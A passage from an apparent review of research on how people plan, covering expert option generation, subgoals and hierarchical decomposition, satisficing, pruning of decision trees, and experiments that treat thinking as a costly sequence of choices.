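Klein's account of this process, the recognition-primed decision model, still includes evaluation. A commander who doubts his first idea imagines carrying it out. He acts on it if he expects it to work, and otherwise changes it or turns to another. He tests options one at a time, without ranking them against each other.

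The commanders rarely felt that they had decided anything, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives. Eleven of the 32 incidents were more than three years old. The researchers did not formally check whether different coders would classify the decisions the same way, and they did not measure how good the decisions were. The interviews are therefore decent evidence that experts seldom remember comparing options, but they provide little evidence that experts' first ideas are good.

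Researchers can check the quality of a chess move, and Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, found that the first moves skilled players think of tend to be good. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, studied athletes who had to say what they would do next in a sports situation. They proposed that experienced people generate options roughly in order of quality, stop after a few, and usually pick the first. The athletes chose their first option more than 60% of the time, and those whose strategies produced fewer options made better and more consistent decisions. People with good first ideas have less reason to keep looking, so this doesn't show that a novice would improve by thinking of fewer options.

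The advantage of the first idea seems to depend on skill. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, gave 34 chess players 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list others, and four more minutes to settle on the best. The extra time didn't help masters, but it did help players just below their level. The players named about three moves per position, and on average the first was better than the second and the second better than the third.

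In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 92 mostly weaker players. The players named 2.2 moves on average and kept their first choice in only 37% of cases. Their first moves were not significantly better than their later ones. Higher-rated players in this group tended to name more moves, contrary to the idea that skill shortens the list. Both studies used the same four positions, so some of these results may be specific to those positions. But the weaker players' lists were short too, so a short list is evidently not a sign of expertise.

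### When the wrong options come to mind

Cached values help only as far as the present resembles the past. Researchers can test what happens when the resemblance weakens by studying Chess960, a variant of chess with the usual rules and pieces. The pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, chosen at random, so an opening move that works well in ordinary chess may be poor. *The Memory Premium* (Salant, Spenkuch and Almog, 2025) examined the first move that about 147,000 experienced players made in their first Chess960 game. A chess program rated every available move.

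Among players facing the same arrangement, those who had used a particular opening move in ordinary chess were 3.8 to 4.5 percentage points more likely to play it than those who had not. That is a large difference, since players chose any given move only about 5% of the time. Going from a very bad move to a very good one raised the likelihood by only about 3.2 points. The preference for familiar moves was stronger when the arrangement looked more like ordinary chess. It shrank with practice but levelled off at about 2.5 points after about 25 games.

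Salant and colleagues calculated that someone who considered only familiar moves, and chose the best of them, would be only slightly worse off in most arrangements. Players' familiar moves were better on average than their unfamiliar ones, except in the arrangements least like ordinary chess. This fits the simulation by Morris and colleagues, in which a short list drawn from experience does well as long as the options' past values correlate with their current ones. However, the chess records can't show that the unfamiliar moves never came to mind, because players may have thought of them and preferred a move whose consequences they knew better.

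Even in a familiar setting, knowing one solution can keep a person from finding a better one. A chess player who spots a standard way to force a win may stop looking and miss a quicker one. Bilalić and colleagues (2008) connect this double effect of knowledge, which helps a person find one solution but can keep them from a better one, to Gestalt psychology's old distinction between reproductive thinking, which applies what a person has already learned, and productive thinking, which goes beyond it. Comparing the options already in mind more carefully won't help the player, because the quicker win isn't among them. Even with a short consideration set, some of the selection in planning happens in whatever process supplies the options.

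People do sometimes notice that their experience doesn't fit the situation. One of the fire commanders led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, with little effect. The room was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed a mismatch with the many house fires he remembered.

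When nothing in memory fits, generating options takes more effort. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, suggest that people then rely less on automatic recall and more on deliberate control of their thinking. The clearest case in the fire study was a blaze at an oil pumping station, which took a week to contain and was unlike anything the local commanders had fought. They compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points and invented new ones at another 4. In all the other incidents combined, commanders compared options at 10 of 134 decision points and invented new ones at 7. Unfamiliarity may not fully explain the difference, because the commanders at the pumping station also had hours to think and usually decided as a group.

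## How do people break a long problem into parts?

People split a long problem into subgoals and plan for each one separately, which is called hierarchical decomposition. A journey abroad, for example, takes hundreds of decisions, and each depends on where the last one left the traveller. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, imagine someone at an office in Cambridge who craves an ice cream that only one shop in Lugo, Spain, makes. Most people say that they would first look up a flight. If pressed, they add a taxi to the airport, and then a walk to the taxi. Nobody starts by planning individual movements, such as standing up and turning left. The traveller can leave the details of each part until she reaches it, so she needn't choose a snack for the airport before she leaves the office.

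### What a midpoint saves

A tree with four options at each of ten steps contains 1,048,576 sequences. Suppose the planner knows where she ought to be after five steps. She can look for the best way to that midpoint and, separately, for the best way on from it. Each half has 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences, so in total she checks

$$2 \times 4^5 = 2{,}048.$$

At one sequence per second, she would finish checking in 34 minutes instead of twelve days. With four subgoals, one after every two steps, she would check only 5 × 4² = 80 sequences.

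The midpoint has to lie on a good path. Her search won't reveal it if it doesn't, because she never looks at sequences that go around the midpoint. She can't try every midpoint either, because 512 of them at 2,048 sequences each would bring her back to 1,048,576. The best way on from the midpoint also must not depend much on how she reached it, for example on how much money she has left.

Splitting the problem saves work but doesn't remove selection error. She still picks the best-looking way to the midpoint and the best-looking way from there to the goal, and any overestimates of the two add up.

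Subgoals also help people who lose track of what they are imagining. Someone with a 10% chance of losing her place at each imagined step would get through a ten-step plan 35% of the time, but 81% of the time if she could cover it in two leaps between subgoals. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* describes simulations of such forgetful planners, in which leaping between subgoals could determine whether they succeeded. Leaping also requires less detailed knowledge. For example, a chess player may know fairly well how likely she is to beat a certain opponent without being able to predict the moves.

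The parts can have parts of their own, as a country contains cities and a city contains streets. Tomov and colleagues describe a planning method for which the work grows roughly as

$$N^{1/L} + L,$$

where N is the number of places and L is the number of levels. With a billion places and nine levels, this comes to 10 + 9 = 19, compared with a billion for a search without levels. The 19 units pay only for the first few moves in the right direction, and the planner works out the rest on the way.

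### Parts that hardly affect each other

Herbert Simon explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why so many problems can be split up. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat soon evens out within a room but passes slowly from room to room. To predict that slow exchange, an engineer needs each room's average temperature and can ignore the cubicles.

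Many plans can be divided into parts that have little effect on each other. A couple planning a wedding can choose the food and the photographer almost separately, because the two choices share little besides a date and a budget. Once the couple have divided the budget, they can make each choice knowing only how much of the budget the other will use. Inventors can work this way too, as the Wright brothers did when they treated wings, engine and control as separate problems. A school timetable is much harder to divide, because moving one class may disrupt three others.

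Simon's argument is about how the world is built, so it explains why decomposition often works without explaining how anyone finds the parts.

### Means-ends analysis on three disks

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell described one way to find the parts of a problem, means-ends analysis, and built it into an early computer program, the General Problem Solver. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks the most important difference, and searches for an action that would remove it. If something prevents that action, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal, which the program handles in the same way.

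The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs, A, B and C. A small, a medium and a large disk lie on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must get all three to peg C, moving one disk at a time and never placing a disk on a smaller one.

The most important difference is that the large disk is on A and belongs on C. It can't move while the other two are on top of it, and it can't go on C while either of them is there, so both must go to B. To get the medium disk to B, the solver must first move the small one to C. This chain of subgoals determines the first move, and the solver works out the rest in the same way.

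| Move | What it achieves |
|---|---|
| 1. Small disk to C | Frees the medium disk and leaves B empty for it |
| 2. Medium disk to B | Uncovers the large disk |
| 3. Small disk to B | Empties C for the large disk |
| 4. Large disk to C | Removes the main difference |
| 5. Small disk to A | Uncovers the medium disk |
| 6. Medium disk to C | Removes the next difference |
| 7. Small disk to C | Completes the tower |

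Of the 1,086 legal seven-move sequences from the starting position, including those that undo earlier moves, only this one solves the puzzle. Means-ends analysis finds it without comparing it with any of the others.

The third move takes the small disk off the peg where it must end up. Someone who tried to make the position look more like the goal with every move would resist this, whereas means-ends analysis allows it because it serves a larger subgoal. But the solver has to know which differences matter most. A person who tried to place the smallest disk first would build up the small and medium disks on C, then have to take both off to let the large one in. The solver also has to remember the reason for each move. Before the first move she holds three nested subgoals in mind, and with ten disks she would hold ten.

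### Where do subgoals come from?

The rules of the Tower of Hanoi suggest subgoals, but a street map or subway network doesn't mark any, and psychologists disagree about how people choose intermediate places to aim for.

Tomov and colleagues propose that people group places into clusters, much as a city's streets form neighbourhoods. The planner first finds a route from cluster to cluster and then works out how to reach the next crossing point, so the crossings serve as subgoals. In their model, people infer the clusters from experience using Bayes' rule:

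$$P(H \mid D) \propto P(D \mid H)\,P(H).$$

H is a possible division into clusters, and D is what the person has seen of the map, the trips and the rewards. The prior, P(H), is higher for divisions with a moderate number of medium-sized clusters. The likelihood, P(D|H), is higher when connections are dense within clusters and sparse between them, when trips tend to start and end in the same cluster, and when places in a cluster give similar rewards.

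To test whether trips alone can create clusters, the researchers had 87 people navigate a virtual subway with ten stations in a ring. Many of the practice trips ran between stations 1 and 3, between 4 and 6, or between 7 and 10, which should make each of these stretches a cluster. The participants then had to go from station 6 to station 1. Both directions take five stops, but one crosses a single boundary between clusters and the other crosses two. 58 participants set off in the direction with one boundary.

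Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, start from what a subgoal is for. They propose that people choose subgoals that keep routes short and also make them quick to plan. The value of a set of subgoals Z is

$$V(Z) = \sum_{s,g} p(s,g)\, \max_{\text{subgoals from } Z} \mathbb{E}\left[-\text{steps} - \text{planning time}\right],$$

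where p(s,g) is how often a trip from s to g comes up. For each trip, the planner uses whichever subgoals in the set help most, or none.

In one example, a woman rarely goes from work to the post office, but she could go by way of a café she knows well. The direct route has 10 steps and takes 12 units of time to plan, while the café route has 12 steps but takes only 6 units to plan. If each step and each unit of planning time counts as −1, the direct route has a value of −22 and the café route −18, so she goes via the café. If she could plan four times as fast, the values would be −13 and −13.5, and she would go direct. Mountaineers make a similar trade in poor visibility with a technique called aiming off, which *A space of goals* discusses as a form of subgoaling. A walker looking for a bridge in fog heads for a point on the stream well to one side of the bridge. The walk is longer, but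 when she reaches the water she knows which way to turn.

The best subgoals in this account depend on how the person searches. Correa and colleagues tried several search methods, including one that checks everything one step ahead, then starts again and checks everything two steps ahead, and so on. On a simple grid, a subgoal halfway to the goal sped up this search but slowed down a random walk, because a random walk can reach the goal without passing the midpoint.

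As a third account, *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) proposes that people divide a problem so that they can describe all its best solutions as briefly as possible, reusing shared pieces. All three accounts predict that people will divide a problem at a bottleneck, such as the only bridge between two halves of a town, so experiments with obvious bottlenecks can't distinguish between them.

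To find networks on which the accounts disagree, Correa and colleagues compared the accounts' predictions on all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight places. They tested people on 30 of these networks. The analysis included 806 people, who each learned one network by making 30 long trips mixed with short ones. The places appeared in random positions around a circle, so distance on the screen didn't show distance in the network. For each of ten trips, participants then said which place they would visit along the way and which place they would set as a subgoal. The table shows the improvement in fit over random choice, so higher numbers are better.

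| What predicts the chosen subgoal | "Visit along the way" | "Set as a subgoal" |
|---|---|---|
| How many shortest routes pass through the place | 4,666 | 5,598 |
| Low planning cost, with repeated deeper search | 3,941 | 5,183 |
| Briefest description of the best routes | 3,073 | 3,930 |
| Clusters of connected places | 3,056 | 3,679 |
| How often the person had visited the place | 2,673 | 3,223 |

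The planning-cost model predicted better than both rival theories, but a simpler measure, betweenness centrality, predicted best. It is high for places that lie on many shortest routes, such as a railway junction. Its predictions are close to those of the planning-cost model, so people may use something like it as a shortcut. They are unlikely to calculate it exactly, because that requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places. Finding the best subgoals by brute force is no easier, and takes more computation than solving the problem directly.

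The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cluster accounts, which predict groups of places. The researchers had to convert those groups into single subgoals, which is awkward when the bottleneck is one place rather than a link between two. The answers are also self-reports. When several routes were equally short, people had taken one through their stated subgoal 75% of the time, but choosing randomly among those routes would have given 71%. Because the instructions suggested setting subgoals, the study is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they would use any unprompted.

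Tomov and colleagues found one result that the effort of planning doesn't readily explain. In another ring of ten places, neighbouring places had similar rewards, and 102 of 174 people preferred the route that crossed fewer boundaries between reward levels. The rewards along the way made no difference to the trip, so dividing the ring by reward didn't make planning easier. The effect is small, but it suggests that people group places for several reasons and then plan with whatever groups they have.

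### Reusing old pieces

A planner who has solved a part before can remember the solution. In Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015), *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, participants moved among six places, and each move won or lost points. Most moves changed the score a little, but three lost 70 points each and one won 140. Starting from a random place, they had to plan a sequence of three to five moves that would give the highest total score.

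The researchers didn't tell people how to split the sequence. People's choices suggested that they usually split it into fragments ending with the 140-point move, then stored and reused them. Different people came to favour different fragments, depending on their early experience of the task. If no useful fragment began where they were, they tended to move one place along and plan from there. Huys and colleagues calculated that the subgoals reduced the computation needed for planning by nearly as much as possible. But the 140-point move was a very conspicuous subgoal, and in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, a commentary on the study, Daniel, Schuck and Niv question whether people would split the task as well without such a cue.

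Reusing a routine can help with a new problem, because parts of the problem may be familiar. In *Habits of Mind*, Éltető and Dayan propose that a practised routine lets a planner jump several steps down the decision tree at once. Someone who could freely combine six five-step routines would have only 6 × 6 = 36 ten-step plans to compare, but she would miss any plan that her routines can't produce. Her routines then work rather like the consideration set, since past experience determines which plans she compares.

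### Leaving things out

People can also make a problem smaller by ignoring some of what is in front of them. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, compare this to using a map, which would be useless if it included every detail of the country. They define the value of a simplified representation c as

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|.$$

Here π_c is the best plan according to the simplified picture, U is how well that plan works in the real situation, and |c| is the number of things included in the picture. If each step and each included obstacle lowers the score by 1, it is worth including a wall that would add six steps if overlooked, but not a wall in a far corner. Someone crossing a living room may back into the couch if they plan how to pull the coffee table but leave the couch out of the plan.

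Ho and colleagues tested this with mazes that participants could see in full. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles in a new arrangement. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and the ratings followed the model's predictions. The researchers also designed mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the path, to test whether people just notice whatever is near it. A distant wall can matter, for example, because it blocks a shortcut. After each of these mazes, people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. They tended to remember the obstacles that mattered for planning, even when these were far from the path.

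Two control groups answered the same questions without having planned a route. One looked at the mazes while doing something else, and the other followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's path. The model still helped to explain what the planners remembered after the researchers controlled for what these groups remembered. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse pointer over them, and people mostly uncovered the ones the model predicted they would. These results are good evidence that people consider only part of a problem when they plan.

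It is less clear how people know what to leave out. The researchers found the best representation by planning with every possible subset of obstacles, which means solving 2⁷ = 128 planning problems for one maze. That would take a person more effort than it saved. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest an easier method: a person starts simulating with very little in mind, looks where the simulation is heading, and adds objects as they become relevant. Their model makes useful predictions while including only a small share of the objects.

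### Where people look before they set off

Eye movements give some evidence of how people form plans. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026) showed 34 people maps of watery landscapes in virtual reality. People studied each map for 15 seconds, then had 30 seconds to steer a boat to two goals. Each map marked three or six possible goal locations, so a good plan had to allow for some of them being empty.

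People's eyes first made long jumps across the map, then shorter ones, while each look lasted longer and fell closer to the route they eventually took. Gordon and colleagues interpret this as hierarchical planning, in which people choose the main destinations first and fill in the route afterwards. That is plausible, but people might make the same eye movements if they glanced over the whole map for an overview and then searched it without subgoals.

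Where people looked gives some support to the idea that they use bottlenecks as subgoals. The best predictor of gaze was how much blocking or opening a spot would change the distances to goals across the whole map. But a similar measure that considered only the distance from the starting point predicted gaze poorly.

Better navigators were quicker to look at the place where they would be able to locate both goals, while weaker ones spent more of the first few seconds looking at the first fork in the route. A subgoal can therefore be a place to learn something as well as to pass through. Looking further ahead was associated with better results only on the most complicated maps.

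### Good parts, poor whole

Decomposition goes wrong when the parts interact and the planner treats them as independent. Suppose a traveller to Lisbon books her flight and then her room. An evening flight costs €60 and an afternoon one €85. A room across the river costs €50 and one near the airport €70. She takes the cheaper option each time and expects to pay €110. But the evening flight lands after the last ferry across the river, so she needs a €50 taxi and pays €160. Any other combination would have been cheaper, even the more expensive flight with the more expensive room, at €155. Comparing flights more carefully wouldn't have revealed the problem, because she had the prices right but overlooked how her choice of flight affected the cost of reaching her room.

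Huys and colleagues found a milder case. From one starting place, the best five moves earned

$$-70 + 140 - 70 - 70 + 140 = 70.$$

Participants chose the best route less often than one worth 60 points. The first fragment of each route ended with the 140-point move, and at that stage the 60-point route was ahead of the best route, which stood at 70. The 60-point route then lost points, while the best route recovered its later losses by making the 140-point move again. Judging the first fragment by itself would favour the poorer route, but so would pruning, because the best route begins with a large loss. The example therefore doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Daniel and colleagues note that the popular route was still the second best.

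Tomov and colleagues used practice trips to make people more likely to set off on a longer route. They removed one station from their subway ring, so that the trip from station 6 to station 1 took four stops in one direction and five in the other. They trained 78 people on trips meant to create clusters that favoured the longer route, and 53 of those people set off that way. People who had practised on random trips did so significantly less often.

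The bias weakened but didn't disappear when people could see the whole map. After the misleading training, 52 of 119 people started on the longer route, compared with about a quarter of those who had practised on random trips. Many people probably planned without subgoals, which is easy when all nine stations are visible. The others kept dividing the trip in the way that had worked on earlier trips, though they could have found the shorter route by counting the stops.

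## Which possibilities do people evaluate, and when do they stop?

Subgoals and short lists make a problem smaller, but they often leave more options than a person wants to examine. A woman moving to a new city may have separated finding a flat from finding a job and still have forty flats to consider. She has to decide which flats to look at, how much to find out about each, and when to stop looking and sign a lease.

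### The first flat that will do

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that people often examine options one at a time and take the first that meets a set standard. This rule is usually called satisficing. A maximizer, by contrast, examines every option and takes the best.

Suppose the woman rates flats out of ten and subtracts 1 point for the time and bus fare each viewing takes. The first five flats on her list would score 5, 7, 6, 9 and 4. If she maximizes over these five, she views all five, takes the 9 and ends up with 9 − 5 = 4. If she satisfices with a standard of 7, she takes the second flat and ends up with 7 − 2 = 5. Satisficing does better here only because the deduction per viewing is large. If it were 0.2 points, maximizing would give her 8 and satisficing 6.6.

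With a standard of 10, she would reject all five flats. Simon suggested that the standard rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they struggle to find them. Someone whose search fails can also look for more options instead of settling for less, and Simon expected persistent people to do this more.

Simon pointed out that a man selling his house may have to answer each offer before he sees the next. He then can't compare them all, so he needs a standard for accepting or refusing, such as regarding anything over $15,000 as satisfactory. This was Simon's reply to the objection that the seller would surely rather have $25,000 than $16,000.

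In an appendix, Simon worked out the best standard for such a seller, which is the price he can expect to get by waiting. Say one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and he must accept the last. Waiting for the third day is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day he should refuse anything lower. His prospects at the start of the second day are therefore

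$$\frac{20{,}000 + 15{,}000 + 15{,}000}{3} \approx 16{,}667,$$

which is the right standard for the first day. He should refuse $15,000 on the first day but may as well accept it on the second. To calculate this, he has to know the chances of every future offer. Simon thought that real sellers start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust.

The rule can greatly reduce the number of possibilities a person has to examine. Simon tried it on two chess positions, where looking eight moves ahead for each side allows about 10²⁴ legal sequences. Because he looked for a clearly winning position instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each case.

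Simon based his proposal on what he called "casual empiricism" and did not claim that people always choose this way. Satisficing doesn't prevent selection error, because a flat is more likely to meet the woman's standard if she overrates it.

### Turning back at a loss

Satisficing ends the whole search, while pruning ends only part of it. A person who prunes drops a branch of the decision tree without examining the rest of it. This saves effort, but she may miss something good there.

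The 2012 experiment by Huys and colleagues used a six-place task much like the one in their later study of subgoals. The 46 volunteers chose between two moves at each place and planned two to eight moves per round. Most moves won or lost 20 pence, one won 140 pence, and the large losses were 70, 100 or 140 pence depending on the volunteer's group.

The large losses often stood in front of the large gain. The table shows the best three-move routes from one starting place.

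| Group's large loss | Best route through the loss | Best route avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | −140 − 20 + 140 = −20 | −20 + 20 − 20 = −20 |
| 100 | −100 − 20 + 140 = 20 | −20 |
| 70 | −70 − 20 + 140 = 50 | −20 |

People in the 140 group could always avoid the large losses without earning less. In the other groups, avoiding them could mean earning less. People in the 70 group usually took the better route in one three-move round, accepting a loss to reach the gain after it. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move round, they tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain.

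To explain such choices, Huys and colleagues fitted a model in which a person may stop imagining a route after any move, and ignores whatever would have followed. If p is the probability of stopping, a move is worth

$$Q(s,a) = r + (1-p)\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The model allows p to be higher after a large loss than after other moves. Take someone in the 100 group who stops after 40% of large losses and 20% of other moves. For her, the two routes in the table are worth

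$$-100 + 0.6\,(-20 + 0.8 \times 140) = -44.8$$

$$-20 + 0.8\,(20 + 0.8 \times (-20)) = -16.8.$$

She will probably take the second route, even though the first earns 40 pence more. The model also accounts for the difference between short and long rounds without assuming that people prune more when a round is harder.

This model, with one further addition, predicted 91% of choices, compared with 77% for a model that examines every route to the end. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after large losses than after other moves. That probability did not differ clearly between the groups, so people seem to have pruned about as much when it cost them money as when it didn't. Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex, and compared it to the way pigeons keep pecking at a light that signals food even when each peck cancels the food. But each group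 had only 15 or 16 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between them.

A person might also avoid these routes after examining them fully, if losses mattered more to her than gains. People in the experiment did weigh losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this didn't explain their choices as well as pruning did. Huys and colleagues also tested whether people used a cached value in place of the part they had pruned, as in the plan-until-habit scheme, but adding this to the model didn't improve it.

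The further addition to the model is that cached values did influence choices in another way. From one place, people could usually win the 140 pence on their next move. When they had only one move left, going there lost them 20 pence and going elsewhere won them 20, but they still went there about 40% of the time.

Volunteers with more symptoms of low mood tended to prune more after large losses. None of them had a diagnosed mood disorder and their symptoms were mild, so the result is only weak evidence about depression as an illness.

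### Leaving out what probably won't happen

When actions have uncertain results, the decision tree has an extra branch for each thing that might go wrong. Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, studied whether people ignore unlikely branches. They analysed the choices of 57 younger adults (aged 18 to 35) and 50 older adults (65 to 75) in a game where players move a spaceship three times among six planets, gaining or losing fuel with each move.

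At every step, the player could move to the next planet, which always worked, or jump to a more distant one. A jump reached its target 90% of the time and landed on each of the two planets beside it 5% of the time. In asteroid fields, the chances were 50% for the target and 25% for each neighbour. Moving has one possible result and jumping has three, so a full plan has 4³ = 64 branches. Someone who assumes that every jump will succeed has only 2³ = 8 to consider.

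Simulated players who made this assumption did as well as full planners in clear space and achieved 89% of the best performance in asteroid fields. They could ignore the failures because they planned again after each one. Models with this kind of pruning also fitted the real players' choices better than models that considered every branch, in both age groups and both conditions.

The players seemed to take some account of risk by marking down the value of jumping. In the best-fitting model, a younger adult typically treated a 90% chance of 100 points as worth 75 points and a 50% chance as worth 25. Older adults treated the same chances as worth 36 and 6. Such heavy discounting offset some of their gains from pruning. Older adults planned about 1.5 steps ahead, compared with 2.2 for younger adults.

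Pruning was a good policy in this game, but Sass and colleagues could not tell whether people had weighed its costs and benefits or dropped unlikely branches automatically. People pruned in both conditions, including the one where jumps failed half the time. The game also had no rare disasters, such as a 5% chance of losing the ship, that would make it unsafe to ignore unlikely branches.

### Thinking as a series of choices

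Rules such as satisficing and pruning describe how people might save effort, but they don't predict when people will use them or how high they will set their standards. In 2022 a team of cognitive scientists proposed a more general account, called the cost-of-thinking model here, which treats planning as a sequence of choices in its own right. At each moment, the planner can examine one more situation she might reach, or she can stop and carry out the plan that looks best. If each examination costs λ in time and effort, then after n of them her net result is

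$$V(\text{final plan}) - \lambda n.$$

V is the reward the final plan brings. When the planner stops, she estimates V by adding up the rewards she has found along the route, using the average reward for any she hasn't examined. An ideal planner chooses what to examine next and when to stop so that the net result is as high as possible on average.

An example shows how an ideal planner decides whether to stop. A woman can take one of two routes, each with two places on it. Each place adds or subtracts 5 or 10 points, with all four results equally likely. She has examined both places on route A and found that each adds 5 points, so A is worth 10. She hasn't examined route B, which is worth 0 on average. She loses 0.5 points for each place she examines.

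Suppose she looks at the first place on B and finds 10 points. A second look would show that B is worth 20, 15, 5 or 0 in total. She would take B in the first two cases and A in the others, so her final plan would be worth

$$\frac{20 + 15 + 10 + 10}{4} = 13.75$$

on average, or 13.25 after paying for the second look. The table gives the same calculation for each thing she might find first.

| First place on B | Best next step | Expected result, less any second look |
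|---|---|---|
| +10 | Look at the second place | 13.25 |
| +5 | Look at the second place | 10.75 |
| −5 | Stop and take A | 10 |
| −10 | Stop and take A | 10 |

The average of the last column is 11. Subtracting 0.5 for the first look leaves 10.5, which is more than the 10 she would get by stopping now, so she should look. If the deduction were 1 point per look, the same calculation would give 9.75, and she should take A right away.

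Someone who considered only the next look would stop in either case. Whatever she found at the first place, B would be worth at most 10, so one look couldn't give her a reason to abandon A. The first look is worthwhile only because it may lead to a second.

### Clicking to look ahead

In the team's first experiment, people could take only eight routes, but they could examine the places along the way in more than 2.7 billion orders. To see which order they used, the researchers hid the rewards and had people click to reveal each one.

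The researchers analysed data from 95 people, who guided a cartoon spider along three-move routes through a web for 25 rounds. Each place hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking on a place revealed its points and triggered a three-second wait, which stood in for the effort of thinking. People could click only on places next to the start or next to one they had already revealed, and they could stop clicking and move the spider at any time.

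With these rewards, an ideal planner mostly examines whichever route looks best so far. People did this with 81.5% of their clicks, counting ties, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. People who clicked more did it less consistently, as the model predicts. Someone who finds looking easy will keep searching for an exceptional route, and an unexplored route is more likely to be exceptional than one already known to be fairly good.

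People were more likely to stop when the best route they had found was worth a lot, as satisficing predicts. They were also more likely to stop when it was well ahead of the second best, which a pure satisficer would ignore. This lead influenced stopping about twice as much as the route's value did. For an ideal planner, it would have had nearly five times as much influence as the value, so people gave the lead less weight than they should have.

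They still did well, earning on average 0.92 points less per round than an ideal planner could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned. The cost-of-thinking model best described 45 people, and the simpler rule of following the best-looking route, combined with various rules for stopping, best described 41. The two are hard to tell apart here because the simpler rule is nearly ideal for this web.

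The second experiment separated them by changing where the extreme rewards lay. 298 people each played in one of three environments, all with four routes of five places. When the extreme rewards came at the start of each route, people tended to compare the first places before going further. When they came only at the end, people tended to follow one route all the way before starting another. When large gains and losses could be anywhere, people decided whether to continue based on the rewards they found. The best search order differs between the environments, and people's clicks changed accordingly.

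In the environment with extreme rewards at the end, people looked past small early losses to find out what came after them. This does not necessarily conflict with the reflex that Huys and colleagues described, because these losses were only 1 point each and people had learned that the early rewards hardly mattered.

### Starting from the beginning

People can also plan backwards from where they want to end up. In a third experiment, 291 people could click on any place in any order. When the largest rewards were at the ends of the routes, people most often clicked on an end first, as an ideal planner would.

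When rewards were similar everywhere, people strongly preferred to work forwards. They clicked on a place whose predecessor they had already revealed 92.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the ideal planner. This bias did little harm, because a planner who always works forwards can do almost as well as the ideal one in that environment.

The preference persisted in a fourth experiment, in which 93 people acted as travel agents and looked for a cheap series of hotels between two cities. They typed a city's name to see its price. Only 7.2% of these searches skipped ahead to a city that didn't follow from one they had checked, and people were more likely to skip when skipping was more useful.

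The researchers suggest two reasons why people start at the beginning. Outside the laboratory, people often have to think forwards to find out which situations they can reach. It is also easier to predict what an action will cause than to work out which action would have caused a given result.

### Does clicking resemble thinking?

Clicks show which possibilities people consider, but having to click may also change how they plan. The screen keeps every revealed reward in view, so people don't lose their place or forget what they found earlier. Someone planning in their head has to remember all this, and might follow one route to its end to avoid keeping track of several. The three-second wait may also make people choose what to examine more carefully than they would in their heads.

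A click also gives people a fact they didn't have, whereas thinking often means working out what follows from things they already know. The fact is always correct, so if a click shows 10 points, the spider will get 10 points. A woman who imagines living in a flat may be wrong about what it would be like. These experiments are therefore good evidence about how people distribute their attention, but poor evidence about how they cope with errors in their own evaluations.

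The researchers think the results still apply to ordinary planning, partly because people worked forwards even when the task gave them no reason to, as if they already had the habit. The results also agree with findings from tasks without clicks, in which people avoid considering what comes after large losses.

In seven of the experiments' eight environments, the cost-of-thinking model described people better than flexible mixtures of simpler rules. The model doesn't explain how people plan so well, because calculating the ideal order of clicks takes far more work than planning the route. In the first experiment, the calculation covers more than four billion possible states of knowledge. A shortcut that considers only the next click would be much easier, but it described people's clicks poorly. People may instead learn good strategies through practice. The experiments gave them plenty of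 it, with immediate feedback and small, fully predictable problems.

### Thinking only as far as necessary

If thinking takes effort, people should look further ahead only when a problem requires it. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues tested this with a phone game in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025). Players had 60 seconds to trace a path through a grid that collected every gem without visiting any point twice. They could undo moves, though this took time.

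In some grids, always going to the nearest gem works. In others it leads to a dead end, and the player has to consider the next two to eight gems together. Eluchans and colleagues wrote eight simple planning programs, each looking a different number of gems ahead. The researchers compared how many gems people collected before they first undid a move with how many each program collected before it finished or got stuck.

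For each kind of grid, the program that looked just far enough ahead to solve it was most often the best match for people. A program that adapted its depth to the grid also matched people better than any program with a fixed depth. But when the researchers let the programs make occasional random moves, which fitted people's results better, the adaptive program did no better than one that always looked eight gems ahead. The analysis also included only the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 of the 90 problems, and they may have been unusually willing to think.

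It is also unclear how a player could know the right depth before solving the grid. She might judge the difficulty from a quick look at the layout. Or she might start with a shallow plan and extend it until it works, which would be satisficing applied to whole plans.

People tended to pass through well-connected points, even when a shorter path was available. Eluchans and colleagues suggest that this keeps options open. A player who avoids the edges of the grid can more easily recover from a plan that turns out to be too short.

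### Less thought when chance takes over

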